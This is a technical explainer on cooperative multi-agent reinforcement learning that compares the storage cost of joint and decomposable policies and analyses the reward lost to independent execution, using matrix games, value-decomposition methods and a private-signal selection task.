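# Joint and Decomposable Policies in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Memory Cost and Loss from Independent Execution

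## What joint and decomposable policies are, and what each costs to store

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how agents that share one reward can learn to act well as a team. The agents might be warehouse robots, units in a video game or drones over a city. By trying actions and seeing what reward follows, they learn a policy, which is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. A team can use a single rule that takes in everything the team knows and chooses all the actions together, or each agent can have its own rule that responds only to what that agent sees. In principle, the single rule never earns less reward, because it can always reproduce what separate rules would do. But written out as a table, it grows exponentially with the number of agents and can already be too large for ten, while separate rules can stay small. How much reward the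 team loses by using separate rules depends on the problem. Researchers have calculated this loss exactly in some cases, bounded it in others, and only measured it elsewhere.

### The decision problem a team faces

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its model with n drones that watch an area and try to keep as many objects as possible in view. An episode runs from step 1 to step H. At each step, drone i has a local state sᵢ, which is its location, and picks an action aᵢ, such as moving north or staying put. Its next location depends, with some randomness, on its current location and its own action. |S| is the number of local states one drone can be in, and |A| is the number of actions it can choose from. The joint state s = (s₁, …, sₙ) contains the locations of all the drones, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) contains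 their actions. The team then receives a single reward r(s, a), the number of distinct objects in view. An object seen by two drones counts only once, so how good a position is for one drone depends on where the others are.

A problem of this form is a cooperative Markov decision process. "Markov" means the probability of the next joint state, P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the present joint state and joint action. "Cooperative" means all agents have the same reward. The drones are a special case because each moves independently, so P(s′ | s, a) is a product of n separate probabilities. In many other problems, one agent's action affects another agent's state.

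The value of a policy is the total reward the team can expect from it. Bellman's equation computes this by working backward from the end of the episode. Let Vₕ(s) be the expected reward from step h onward when the team is in joint state s, with a value of zero once step H is over. Then

Vₕ(s) = Σₐ πₕ(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) ],

where πₕ(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks joint action a at step h. In words: for each joint action, add the immediate reward to the expected value of wherever the team lands, then average over the actions the policy might pick. Putting a maximum over actions in place of that average gives the best value that any policy can reach.

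A real drone knows its own location and sees what lies below it, but it may not know where its teammates are. The standard model for this is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) defines it by adding two components to those above: a set of possible observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations once a joint action has led to a new state. All agents act simultaneously, each using only its own observations. Since one observation may reveal little, an agent often does better to act on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done since the episode began. Amato warns that a rule using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. If the objects stay put, the drones are a mild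 case of partial observability, because the drones' combined locations give the whole joint state, even though no single drone knows it.

### Joint, action-factored and decomposable policies

A joint policy maps the whole team's information to a probability distribution over joint actions:

πₕ(a₁, …, aₙ | s₁, …, sₙ).

A joint policy can make the drones' choices depend on each other in any way, for instance by sending drone 1 north exactly when drone 2 goes south.

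An action-factored policy is a product of one rule per agent, and every rule still takes in the whole joint state:

πₕ(a | s) = π₁,ₕ(a₁ | s₁, …, sₙ) × … × πₙ,ₕ(aₙ | s₁, …, sₙ).

Multiplying the probabilities means that, once the joint state is known, the agents draw their actions independently.

A decomposable policy is also a product of one rule per agent, but each rule takes in only that agent's own state:

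πₕ(a | s) = π₁,ₕ(a₁ | s₁) × … × πₙ,ₕ(aₙ | sₙ).

This is the definition that Chen and colleagues give. In a general Dec-POMDP the agent's observation history takes the place of sᵢ.

Every decomposable policy is action-factored, and every action-factored policy is a joint policy, but the reverse is not true in either case. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) gives an example of a joint policy that is not action-factored. One chooser picks the drink, vodka or milk, and another picks the food, pickles or cereal. Suppose the best diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal 90% of the time. Two independent choosers can match those rates for each item, but they will then combine vodka with cereal in 9% of meals and milk with pickles in another 9%, so no product of two separate rules yields the intended mixture.

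Authors use the term "joint policy" differently. Amato, like much of the Dec-POMDP literature, uses it for a set of local rules, one per agent, which is a decomposable policy in the sense just defined.

### Counting the entries

A table for a joint policy needs one probability for each combination of joint state, joint action and time step. There are |S|ⁿ joint states and |A|ⁿ joint actions, so the table holds |S|ⁿ |A|ⁿ H numbers. An action-factored policy replaces the single distribution over joint actions with n distributions, one over each agent's actions, which gives n |S|ⁿ |A| H numbers. A decomposable policy needs one |S| by |A| table per agent at each step, or n |S| |A| H numbers in all.

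With ten drones, ten locations, five possible moves per drone and a single time step, the joint table has about 9.8 × 10¹⁶ entries (10¹⁰ × 5¹⁰). The action-factored policy has 5 × 10¹¹ entries (10 × 10¹⁰ × 5), and the decomposable policy has 500 (10 × 10 × 5).

| Policy class | Numbers stored, 2 drones | Numbers stored, 10 drones | Memory for 10 drones, 8 bytes per number | Memory for 10 drones if deterministic |
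| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 2,500 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 780 petabytes | 29 gigabytes |
| Action-factored | 1,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 4 terabytes | 29 gigabytes |
| Decomposable | 100 | 500 | 4 kilobytes | 29 bytes |

For two drones, the choice between a joint and a decomposable policy hardly matters for storage. Each drone after the second makes the joint table 50 times larger but adds only 50 numbers to the decomposable one.

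With ten drones, factoring the actions shrinks the table by a factor of about 195,000, because it replaces 5¹⁰ action combinations with 10 lists of 5. The table is still impractically large, because each agent's rule needs an answer for every one of the team's 10¹⁰ joint states. Restricting what each agent's rule may depend on removes the need to list these joint states and shrinks the table by a further factor of a billion.

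*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, a 2026 paper, describes an intermediate restriction in which "group decentralized" agents see only the states of agents in their own group. If the ten drones flew in pairs and each drone's rule used both drones' locations, the count would be 10 × 10² × 5 = 5,000.

Storing an arbitrary stochastic joint policy takes 780 petabytes, but a team can act optimally with far less. A finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it picks one joint action in each joint state with certainty. Such a policy can be stored as a list of joint actions, one for each joint state, without any probabilities. Identifying one of 5¹⁰ joint actions takes a little over 23 bits, so the list for all 10¹⁰ joint states takes about 29 gigabytes per time step, which fits on a phone. Storage still grows exponentially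 with the number of drones, and five more would multiply the number of joint states by 100,000.

A joint policy is harder to evaluate than to store. Bellman's equation has a term for every joint state and joint action, each containing a sum over all |S|ⁿ possible next joint states. Chen and colleagues put the total at order |S|²ⁿ |A|ⁿ H. For the ten drones, that is about 10²⁷ operations per time step, which would take about 31 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Since each drone moves independently, summing over the drones' next locations one drone at a time reduces the count to order |S|ⁿ⁺¹ |A|ⁿ H, which would take the same machine seconds. This count is still exponential in n, and the method does not work when agents affect each other's movements.

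A policy with a short table can still take a lot of computation to evaluate. The reward under a decomposable policy may depend on where every agent is, so computing its expectation exactly can mean going through all the joint configurations. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the expectation by sampling trajectories and averaging.

All these counts are for tables. A neural network that computes action probabilities from the joint state can be far smaller than the table it replaces, and trained team policies rely on this. The small count for decomposable policies applies only when each agent's rule uses just the current local state. A table over observation histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

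### What it takes to run a joint policy

Even if the team has the 29 gigabytes to store the table, the drones must communicate in flight to use it. In Amato's description of centralized execution, a controller keeps the current information of all the agents, chooses the joint action, sends each agent its part, and collects the new observations before the next step. This assumes fast, free and perfect communication. A drone's message needs only four bits to name one of ten locations, but at every step, all the messages must arrive before any drone moves. If one drone loses radio contact, the joint state could be any of ten, and the table has no row for an unknown location.

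The drones don't need a central controller if each one receives every drone's location. Each can then look up the joint state in its own copy of a deterministic table and carry out its part of the entry. A drone that stores only its own part of each entry needs 2.9 gigabytes. Amato calls splitting a policy this way trivial once someone has computed it centrally.

When the agents work out the table for themselves, ties become a problem. Boutilier (1996, posted online in 2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, considers two agents who can each go left or right and who score 1 if they end up in the same place. Both going left is optimal, and so is both going right. Each agent can know this and still not know which way to go, and if each picks at random, they average half the best possible score. Boutilier's remedies are to communicate, to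 adopt a convention (like driving on the right), or to learn one through repeated play. A joint policy therefore needs either one decision-maker or a rule that all the agents share. If the policy is stochastic, the agents also need a shared source of random numbers so that they all draw the same combination.

### Policy-class loss and learning loss

The joint optimum is the highest expected team reward that any joint policy can reach when the agents pool all their information. The policy-class loss is the joint optimum minus the value of the best decomposable policy. This loss is a property of the problem, so training cannot reduce it. The learning loss is the value of the best policy in a class minus the value of the policy an algorithm finds in that class. It depends on the algorithm, the data and the starting point.

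Policy-class loss could in principle come from two places, since a decomposable policy both makes the agents choose independently and withholds their teammates' information. The action-factored class separates the two:

policy-class loss = (joint optimum − best action-factored value) + (best action-factored value − best decomposable value).

When the goal is expected reward, the part of the loss due to independent choice is zero. Some deterministic joint policy is optimal, and every deterministic joint policy is already action-factored, because each agent's part of the joint action is a rule of its own. Any loss in the best case therefore comes from agents lacking information. This loss can be nonzero. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) states that some Dec-POMDPs have a deterministic optimal joint policy outside the class of independent policies, and treats this as a limit on what the class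 can represent, which better optimization would not remove.

The most common approach to learning is centralized training with decentralized execution, in which the algorithm learns with the whole team's information and each agent then acts on its own. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea through the planning literature to the economic theory of teams in the 1950s. One popular version is value decomposition, which learns the team's value as a combination of per-agent values, so that each agent can pick its own best action. Centralized training may help an algorithm find a better decomposable policy, but the result cannot exceed the value of the best decomposable policy, and learning adds its own losses.

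*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the entire shortfall is learning loss. Two agents in a single, fully visible state each choose a or b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two agents choose a. The expected reward is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq, and its slope in p is 3q − 1. If q is below one third, the first agent raises the reward by choosing a less often, and the same is true of the second agent if p is below one third. Policy-gradient learning moves each probability in the direction that raises the expected reward, so if both start below one third, they fall to p = q = 0, where the team earns 1. The best pair of separate rules, in which both agents always choose a, earns 2, so the policy-class loss is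 zero and the learning loss is 1. For a single learner that controls the probabilities of all four joint actions, the expected reward is linear in those probabilities and has no local maximum below 2.

In a second example from the same paper, one agent chooses ℓ or r without seeing a hidden state that moves among L, M and R, and the team earns 1 in L or R and nothing in M. When the agent chooses each action half the time, the team averages 2/3 and the gradient is zero, although choosing ℓ only a quarter of the time would earn 10/13. But the even split is the minimum of the reward curve, so after any small change to the policy, a learner would move away from it. Always choosing ℓ brings the hidden state to L and keeps it there, for an average of 1, the most that any joint policy could earn. The policy-class loss is therefore zero again, even though the agent can't see the hidden state.

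Decomposable policies may be easy to store, but the best of them can be much harder to find than the best joint policy, because the right action for one agent depends on what its teammates do in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Solving an ordinary Markov decision process takes time polynomial in the number of joint states, which is already a long time when there are 10¹⁰ of them. Amato notes that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which means it takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case.

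Experiments seldom isolate either loss. The usual comparison trains one team with a joint policy and another with a decomposable one, and reports the difference in reward. That difference equals the policy-class loss, plus the learning loss of the decomposable team, minus the learning loss of the joint team. If the joint team has trouble learning in its enormous space, the measured difference can be near zero or negative even when the policy-class loss is substantial. The error bound in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a single number can combine several sources of error. For a method that writes the team's value as a sum of terms over small groups of agents, it sums the errors from that simplification, from choosing the joint action only approximately, from finite data, and from the neural network's limited ability to represent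 the values.

The loss from independent execution also depends on how it is measured. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that imitate an expert planner, and measures their shortfall by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that the smallest divergence any set of independent agents can reach is the sum of two terms. The first is the dependence that remains among the expert's actions once all the information is known. The second is the information about each agent's action that only its teammates have. Any learning error adds to this minimum.

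Their example is a corridor one robot wide, with a robot at each end that needs to get through. The expert sends Blue first half the time and Red first the other half. Robots that copy these odds independently collide a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter. Three trained policies that sample each robot's action separately did about as badly, with roughly half of their joint actions valid. Even the best independent policies have a KL divergence from the expert of log 2, or one bit. A fixed rule that Blue always goes first can be split into a separate rule for each robot, and by symmetry it gets both robots through as quickly as the expert does. It therefore loses no reward, even though its KL divergence from the expert is infinite because it never lets Red go first.

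## Two agents who see the same thing: games where independence need not cost anything

In the corridor, the robots can each follow a fixed order of passage independently, and the team earns as much reward as it would with the expert's coin flip. More generally, when all the agents see the full state, some set of separate policies always matches the best joint policy, so any shortfall is learning loss. That loss can be large even when two agents have only two or three actions each.

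### Why separate rules lose nothing

If every agent sees the joint state s, each agent's own observation contains all the information the team has, so decomposable and action-factored policies are the same.

The proof works backward from the last step. At step H, a policy's expected reward in state s is the average of r(s, a) over the joint actions it might pick. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the team does at least as well by always picking one joint action with the highest r(s, a). At an earlier step h, let V*ₕ₊₁ be the best value the team can reach from the next step onward. Each joint action then has a score,

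Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*ₕ₊₁(s′),

and no policy can do better from here than its average score. Again, a single joint action a*ₕ(s) with the highest score is at least as good as any mixture. Repeating this back to step 1 gives a deterministic joint policy that no other joint policy beats.

We can split the optimal joint policy by giving each agent i the rule "in state s at step h, play the i-th part of a*ₕ(s)". The product of these n rules puts probability 1 on a*ₕ(s), so it is the same as the joint policy. The best decomposable value therefore equals the joint optimum, and the policy-class loss is zero. The agents need a shared convention for breaking ties.

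Each rule still needs an entry for every joint state, so this result does nothing for memory.

### Why shared randomness doesn't help

A joint policy can also correlate the agents' actions at random, as the corridor expert does. Agents with separate rules can do the same if they share a random number. Say they draw z before the episode, with probability w(z), and then follow a set of rules πᶻ. If J(π) is the expected reward of a policy π, the team expects

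Σ_z w(z) J(πᶻ) ≤ max_z J(πᶻ).

A mixture is no better than its best component. If the agents agree in advance to act as though the best z had come up, they do at least as well without drawing anything. Fresh shared coins at every step add nothing either, because the agents could toss all of them before the start. (This assumes that a rule may change from step to step, as πₕ does.)

The argument does not require the agents to see the full state, so it also covers agents with private observations. It does require z to be independent of the state of the world, because a z correlated with a hidden state gives the agents information that can raise the reward. The argument also applies only to expected reward. If the team has to match a set of frequencies, as in the example with vodka and cereal, a mixture can succeed even when each of its components fails.

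### A two-by-two game with a trap

In the game from Zhang and colleagues, two agents receive 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ. Gradient learning gets stuck at a payoff of 1 if p and q, the agents' probabilities of choosing a, both start below one third. Those starting points fill one ninth of the square of possible values of (p, q). All the starting points that lead to this outcome together fill two ninths.

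To see this, let the learner take infinitely small steps uphill on the expected reward, 1 − p − q + 3pq, and let a probability that reaches 0 or 1 stay there for as long as the slope points outward. Inside the square,

dp/dt = 3q − 1 and dq/dt = 3p − 1, so d(p + q)/dt = 3(p + q) − 2.

If p + q starts below 2/3, it falls at an increasing rate until one probability, say q, reaches 0. This can happen only when p is below 1/3, since otherwise q would not be falling. Then p falls at rate 1 until it also reaches 0. If p + q starts above 2/3, both probabilities reach 1 by similar reasoning. If p + q starts at exactly 2/3, both probabilities approach 1/3, where the value is only 2/3.

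The bad starts therefore form a triangle with two sides of length 2/3 and an area of ½ × 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. A team that starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.05 is in this triangle, even though its first agent initially prefers a. Over uniformly random starts, the average learning loss is 2/9, or about 0.22. With a softmax parameterization, the boundary is no longer straight, but starts with both probabilities below one third still lead to the worse corner.

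The size of the trap depends on the rewards. Raising the reward for two a's from 2 to 9 shrinks the triangle to 2% of the square. Keeping that reward at 2 and imposing a penalty of 10 for a mismatch enlarges it to 46%.

Zhang and colleagues address this by adding a bonus for entropy, which is highest when an agent chooses each action with equal probability. They prove that if the bonus is large enough, the objective has a single peak and their algorithm converges to it, up to estimation and approximation errors. But the bonus also moves the peak away from the policy with the highest reward. In the two-by-two game, any weight above 3/4 on the two agents' entropies (in natural logarithms) removes the second peak. Near that weight, the remaining peak is at p = q ≈ 0.91, where the team earns about 1.66, less than the 1.78 that plain gradient ascent averages over random starts. The team does better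 if it later removes the bonus, because plain gradient ascent from 0.91 leads to a reward of 2.

### The Climb Game

The Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, has three actions per agent and heavy penalties next to the best outcome.

| | Agent 1 plays 1 | Agent 1 plays 2 | Agent 1 plays 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 2 plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
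| **Agent 2 plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, ran nine algorithms on the game before turning to a maintenance benchmark. They trained each algorithm from 30 random seeds for 2.5 million steps and scored each run by its best checkpoint. Each episode repeats the game 25 times, so the highest possible return is 25 × 11 = 275. The agents observe nothing, so they all have the same information.

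| Algorithm | What it learns | Return (optimum 275) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint double DQN | A value for each of the nine joint actions | 275 |
| Joint actor–critic | One distribution over the nine joint actions | 275 |
| DCMAC | A separate distribution for each agent, given the whole team's information | 175 |
| IACC-PS | A separate distribution for each agent, given its own information | Mostly 175 |
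| QMIX-PS | Per-agent values, combined monotonically | 275 only in outlier runs |
| VDN-PS | Per-agent values, added together | At most 150 |

DCMAC is an action-factored learner. Its policy class includes "both agents always play 1", which earns 275, so its shortfall of 100 is entirely learning loss.

The payoffs suggest how it arises. Early in training, each agent's teammate acts roughly at random. Against a teammate who picks uniformly, agent 1 averages −6.3 with action 1, −7.7 with action 2 and 3.7 with action 3. Agent 2 also does best with action 3. But once agent 1 plays action 3, agent 2 can raise the team's reward from 5 to 6 by switching to action 2. Agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by switching to action 2 as well. After that, any change by one agent alone lowers the reward, to −30 if the agent switches to action 1. Earning 7 in each of 25 rounds gives DCMAC's total of 175.

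Researchers call this relative overgeneralization. Agents settle on actions that do well on average against their teammates' current behavior and miss the best combination. If agent 2 mixes actions 1 and 2, action 1 is agent 1's best reply only when agent 2 plays action 1 more than 77% of the time. A joint learner avoids this problem because it can make the pair (1, 1) more likely without also making (1, 2) more likely.

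Bhustali and colleagues offer the separate distributions as one possible explanation for DCMAC's result. They tuned the algorithms on a maintenance problem, so other settings might do better on this game. But the trap does not depend on tuning. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that it exists for any smooth parameterization that can express all products of separate rules. In the paper's example, two agents who choose the same action receive a reward of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to |A|, depending on the action, and they receive nothing if their actions differ. Every matching pair is a local optimum. If both agents shift a small probability ε to a better action, they reach the better pair with probability ε² but mismatch with probability about 2ε. For each inferior pair, there is a region of starting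 points that gradient descent with small steps never leaves.

### How value decomposition misjudges these games

VDN, the additive form of value decomposition, writes the team's value as Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂). Any such table must satisfy

Q(1, 1) + Q(2, 2) = Q(1, 2) + Q(2, 1),

since both sides add up the same four per-agent values. In the Climb Game the left side is 18 and the right side is −60. The additive table that fits all nine outcomes best, by least squares, puts the best pair at −9.2 and recommends (3, 3), which is worth 5. The best VDN run of Bhustali and colleagues learned a similar table. It valued the best pair at −8.95 and played a pair worth 6, which it valued almost correctly at 5.99.

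QMIX can combine the agents' values in any way, provided the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. This is more flexible, but each agent must still rank its own actions the same way whatever its teammate does. The Climb Game does not meet that requirement, because agent 1 should prefer action 1 to action 2 if its teammate plays 1, and the reverse if its teammate plays 2. The best QMIX run nevertheless found the optimum. It estimated the value of (1, 1) as 11.10, close to the true value, and that of (2, 2) as −9.54, although that pair is worth 7.

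So a table with wrong values can still rank the right actions highest. Even an additive table can rank any chosen joint action highest, by assigning 1 to each agent's part of it and 0 to that agent's other actions. The policy-class loss is zero here too. Value decomposition goes wrong because it fits the values of all the outcomes it samples, and the fit can favor the wrong actions.

Bhustali and colleagues show this in a small repair game. Two components have failed, and each of two agents can repair its own component or do nothing. Say the repairs cost 1 and 3, and a system failure costs 20. Both agents should repair if the system needs both components, but only the first should if either component is enough. In both systems, the additive fit values repairing above doing nothing by half the failure cost minus the agent's own repair cost, which is 9 for the first agent and 7 for the second.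 Both agents therefore repair, and in the system that needs only one component, the repairs cost 4 instead of 1. Bhustali and colleagues also conclude that QMIX cannot represent the best joint action in that system, but their proof shows only that QMIX cannot reproduce the rewards. With these costs, the best least-squares monotonic fit gives the same value to repairing only the cheaper component and repairing both, so it does not favor the cheaper option.

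QPLEX, a more expressive decomposition, can represent any table of team values, but Ye and colleagues show that it can still get stuck. In their example, the team earns −20 if both agents play 0, 9 if both play 1, and 10 if they differ. Suppose each agent's values start out higher for action 1. The pair (1, 1) must then have the highest team value, and the closest fit under this constraint gives all three good outcomes their average, 29/3. Small adjustments make the fit worse, so the team keeps playing (1, 1) and earns 9 instead of 10.

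### Many equally good optima

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?*, study the permutation game, in which policy gradients do better than value decomposition. Each of n agents picks a number from 1 to n, and the team earns 1 if all the picks differ and 0 otherwise, so there are n! optimal joint actions.

For two agents, value decomposition cannot represent these payoffs if the best joint actions must be exactly the combinations of the agents' individually best actions. If either agent values one number above the other, that agent must choose it in every best joint action, but (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give a payoff of 1. If neither agent has a preference, all four joint actions must be best, but two of them give a payoff of 0. Ye and colleagues use a weaker condition, which lets other joint actions tie with the one the agents choose,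 and QPLEX can represent the game under that condition.

Policy gradients easily find an optimum here, and having several optima does no harm when they are all equally good. If p and q are the probabilities that the two agents pick 1, the expected reward is p + q − 2pq, and the difference p − q grows at a rate of 2(p − q). Any initial difference therefore grows until one agent always picks 1 and the other always picks 2.

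The agents do need different rules. Two agents that follow the same rule, with separate random draws, succeed at most half the time, and four succeed at most 4!/4⁴ = 9.4% of the time. This policy-class loss comes from making the rules identical. Agents that share one neural network can avoid it if each also gives the network its own identity number.

Fu and colleagues also train autoregressive policies, in which each agent sees the actions of the agents before it. A single such policy can cover all n! optima, while separate rules reach only one. The extra variety cannot raise the expected reward, by the shared-randomness argument.

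### Training in sequence, then splitting

Ye and colleagues' remedy is to train the team as a single learner and split the result afterward. The agents pick actions in order, each knowing the earlier picks, and the reward arrives after the last pick. This turns each time step into n smaller steps of an ordinary single-agent problem, whose state is s together with the actions picked so far. In the Climb Game, agent 2's best reply earns 11 if agent 1 plays 1, 7 if agent 1 plays 2 and 6 if agent 1 plays 3, so agent 1 plays 1.

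The agents don't need to observe each other's actions during execution. Under a deterministic policy, agent 1's action depends only on s, so agent 2 can compute it and substitute it into its own rule. Agent 3 does the same with the first two actions, and so on, until every agent's rule depends only on s. If the learned policy is random, the method takes each agent's most probable action. This loses nothing when the policy is optimal, because an optimal policy mixes only among optimal actions, but it can make a suboptimal policy worse. For example, a policy that picks a joint action worth 10 with probability 0.4 and one worth 0 with probability 0.6 averages 4, but always taking the more probable action yields 0.

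Ye and colleagues prove that if the single-agent algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy, the resulting separate rules are optimal too. They tested a version on ten games with five actions per agent and told the agents which game they were playing. Their method reached the optimum, while none of six standard methods, including VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and two policy-gradient algorithms, solved all ten.

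The sequence removes the trap only if the single-agent algorithm keeps exploring. In the two-by-two game, suppose agent 1 stops choosing a before agent 2 has learned to respond to it with a at least half the time. Agent 2 then gets no more practice at responding to a, agent 1 has no reason to return to it, and projected gradient ascent stays at a reward of 1. Q-learning that keeps trying every action would escape.

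The method also keeps the exponentially large table during training. The sequential version has up to twice as many entries as the original, which is still about 10¹⁷ for the ten drones. Episodes also become n times as long, which can increase the amount of data an algorithm needs.

### A theorem that seems to contradict all this

Theorem 3.1 of *Action-Graph Policies* is the earlier claim that independent agents sometimes cannot carry out a deterministic optimal joint policy. The proof begins with two agents who observe nothing and earn 1 if their actions match. If both always play 0, they earn 1, so acting independently loses them nothing, as the paper acknowledges in the proof.

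The proof then adds a hidden state s, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and gives a reward of 1 only if both actions equal s. A joint policy that reads s earns 1. Agents who can't see s and play 1 with probabilities p and q earn ½(1 − p)(1 − q) + ½pq, which is at most ½.

In this comparison, the joint policy sees s but the agents do not. Neither agent observes s, so a joint policy based on their pooled information can't see it either. Such a policy earns half the total probability it puts on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is also at most ½. The joint optimum is therefore ½, and the policy-class loss in this example is zero.

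The theorem is still true, and a small change to the example proves it. Suppose only agent 1 sees s. The team earns 1 if the agents pool their information. Otherwise, agent 2's action matches s only half the time whatever rule it follows, so the team earns at most ½, and the loss of ½ comes entirely from agent 2 not knowing s.

According to the paper's next theorem, value decomposition can represent the team's values exactly and still lead the agents to the wrong joint action. In its example, the team's reward is 3 if both agents play 0, 2 if both play 1, and −1 otherwise. Each of these values is the sum of one term per agent and a term for the pair. In the proof, each agent's own term is higher for action 1, so agents that maximize their own terms both play 1 and receive 2. But if each agent's own term is instead 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, and the pair term makes up the difference,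 the totals are the same and the agents receive 3.

*Action-Graph Policies* also argues that independent agents cannot reliably satisfy a constraint such as "exactly two of five drones climb". It calculates a maximum success rate of 34.56%, reached when each drone climbs with probability 2/5. This is the maximum only if all five drones must use the same probability. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, the team succeeds every time. A fixed assignment stops working when private signals determine which drones should climb, as they do in the paper's experiments.

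## Choosing the right agents from private signals

The main test in *Action-Graph Policies* is a selection task that a fixed assignment rarely solves. Each of n agents sees a private number uᵢ, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which might stand for a drone's battery level. Each agent then acts or stays idle, and the team succeeds only if the agents that act are exactly the m agents with the highest numbers. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the joint optimum is 1, because a team that pools its numbers can simply rank them. (The paper scores failure as −1, which doubles every difference in reward.)

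### Two agents

With n = 2 and m = 1, the agent with the higher number must act and the other must stay idle. Suppose agent 2 follows some rule, and let G be the overall probability that it acts. Agent 1 sees the number x. If agent 1 acts, the team succeeds when u₂ is below x and agent 2 stays idle, which has probability x − P(u₂ < x and agent 2 acts). If agent 1 stays idle, the team succeeds when u₂ is above x and agent 2 acts. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

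x − P(u₂ < x and agent 2 acts) − P(u₂ > x and agent 2 acts) = x − G.

So agent 1 should act when x is above G and stay idle when it is below. Each agent has a threshold rule that is a best response to whatever the other does. We can therefore replace any pair of rules with a pair of thresholds, one agent at a time, without lowering the team's chance of success.

Now let agent i act when uᵢ is above tᵢ, with t₁ ≤ t₂. Agent 2 acts alone with probability t₁(1 − t₂), and it always has the higher number when it does. Agent 1 acts alone with probability (1 − t₁)t₂, but it is the wrong agent if both numbers lie between the thresholds and agent 2's is higher. That happens with probability (t₂ − t₁)²/2. Writing s for t₁ + t₂, the probability of success is

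t₁(1 − t₂) + (1 − t₁)t₂ − (t₂ − t₁)²/2 = s − s²/2.

The value s − s²/2 is highest at s = 1, where it equals 1/2. The policy-class loss is therefore 1/2, and all of it comes from the agents not knowing each other's numbers. Because s − s²/2 has a single peak, gradient ascent on the thresholds reaches it from any start, whereas in the Climb Game it can get stuck at a worse solution.

Every pair of thresholds that adds up to 1 does equally well. One such pair is t₁ = 0 and t₂ = 1, where agent 1 always acts and agent 2 never does, so two independent agents gain nothing from looking at their numbers.

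### Larger teams

Private numbers do help larger teams. Threshold rules are still best responses, because a higher number makes an agent more likely to belong among the top m and less likely to belong outside it. If all the agents use the same threshold, the agents above it always have the highest numbers, so the team succeeds whenever exactly m agents are above it. When each agent acts with probability p, the chance of this is

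C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m agents from n. The best p is m/n. For n = 6 and m = 2, the formula gives 0.329, which *Action-Graph Policies* states as the limit for independent agents.

The paper derives this limit only for agents that all act with the same probability. Its limit of 0.3456 for the five drones also depends on this assumption, and a fixed assignment beats it. In the selection task, naming two of the six agents in advance picks the right pair only one time in 15, but unequal thresholds might still beat equal ones.

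They don't. Take two agents with thresholds p < q, and fix the numbers and actions of all the others. Let L be the highest number among the others that stay idle, and U the lowest among those that act. The team can succeed only if L is below U. Now raise p and lower q by the same small amount:

- If m others act, both agents in the pair must be idle and below U. The probability of this is min(p, U) × min(q, U), which never falls as p and q approach each other.
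- If m − 2 others act, both must act and be above L, and the mirror image of the same argument applies.
- If m − 1 others act, exactly one of the pair must act, much as in the two-agent game. Success depends only on p + q unless L or U lies between the two thresholds, and in that case bringing them closer never hurts.

Repeatedly averaging pairs of thresholds makes them all equal without reducing the chance of success, so 0.329 is the exact maximum for decomposable policies. The policy-class loss is therefore 0.671.

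| Agents (n) | Agents to select (m) | Success if named in advance | Best decomposable policy | Joint optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.402 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.329 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.370 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | About 10⁻²⁹ | 0.080 | 1 |

The case m = 1 has a long history in wireless networks, where many devices share a channel and the one with the strongest signal should transmit. In channel-aware ALOHA, each device transmits only if its own signal is above a threshold. *On Scaling Laws of Diversity Schemes in Decentralized Estimation* (2010) gives the scheme's chance of success as (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the formula above with m = 1 and falls toward 1/e, or about 0.368, as n grows. The survey *On Wireless Link Scheduling and Flow Control* (2008) reports the same limit for the scheme's throughput relative to a scheduler that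 knows every device's signal. If the team must instead select half its members, the chance of success falls toward zero as the team grows.

### The experiment with six agents

*Action-Graph Policies* trained its own method and seven baselines on the task with n = 6 and m = 2, for three million one-step episodes and with five random seeds each. In evaluation, every agent took its highest-scoring action. The new method succeeded 95.7% of the time, while the baselines' success rates ranged from 23.2% (QMIX) to 45.0% (Deep Coordination Graphs, or DCG).

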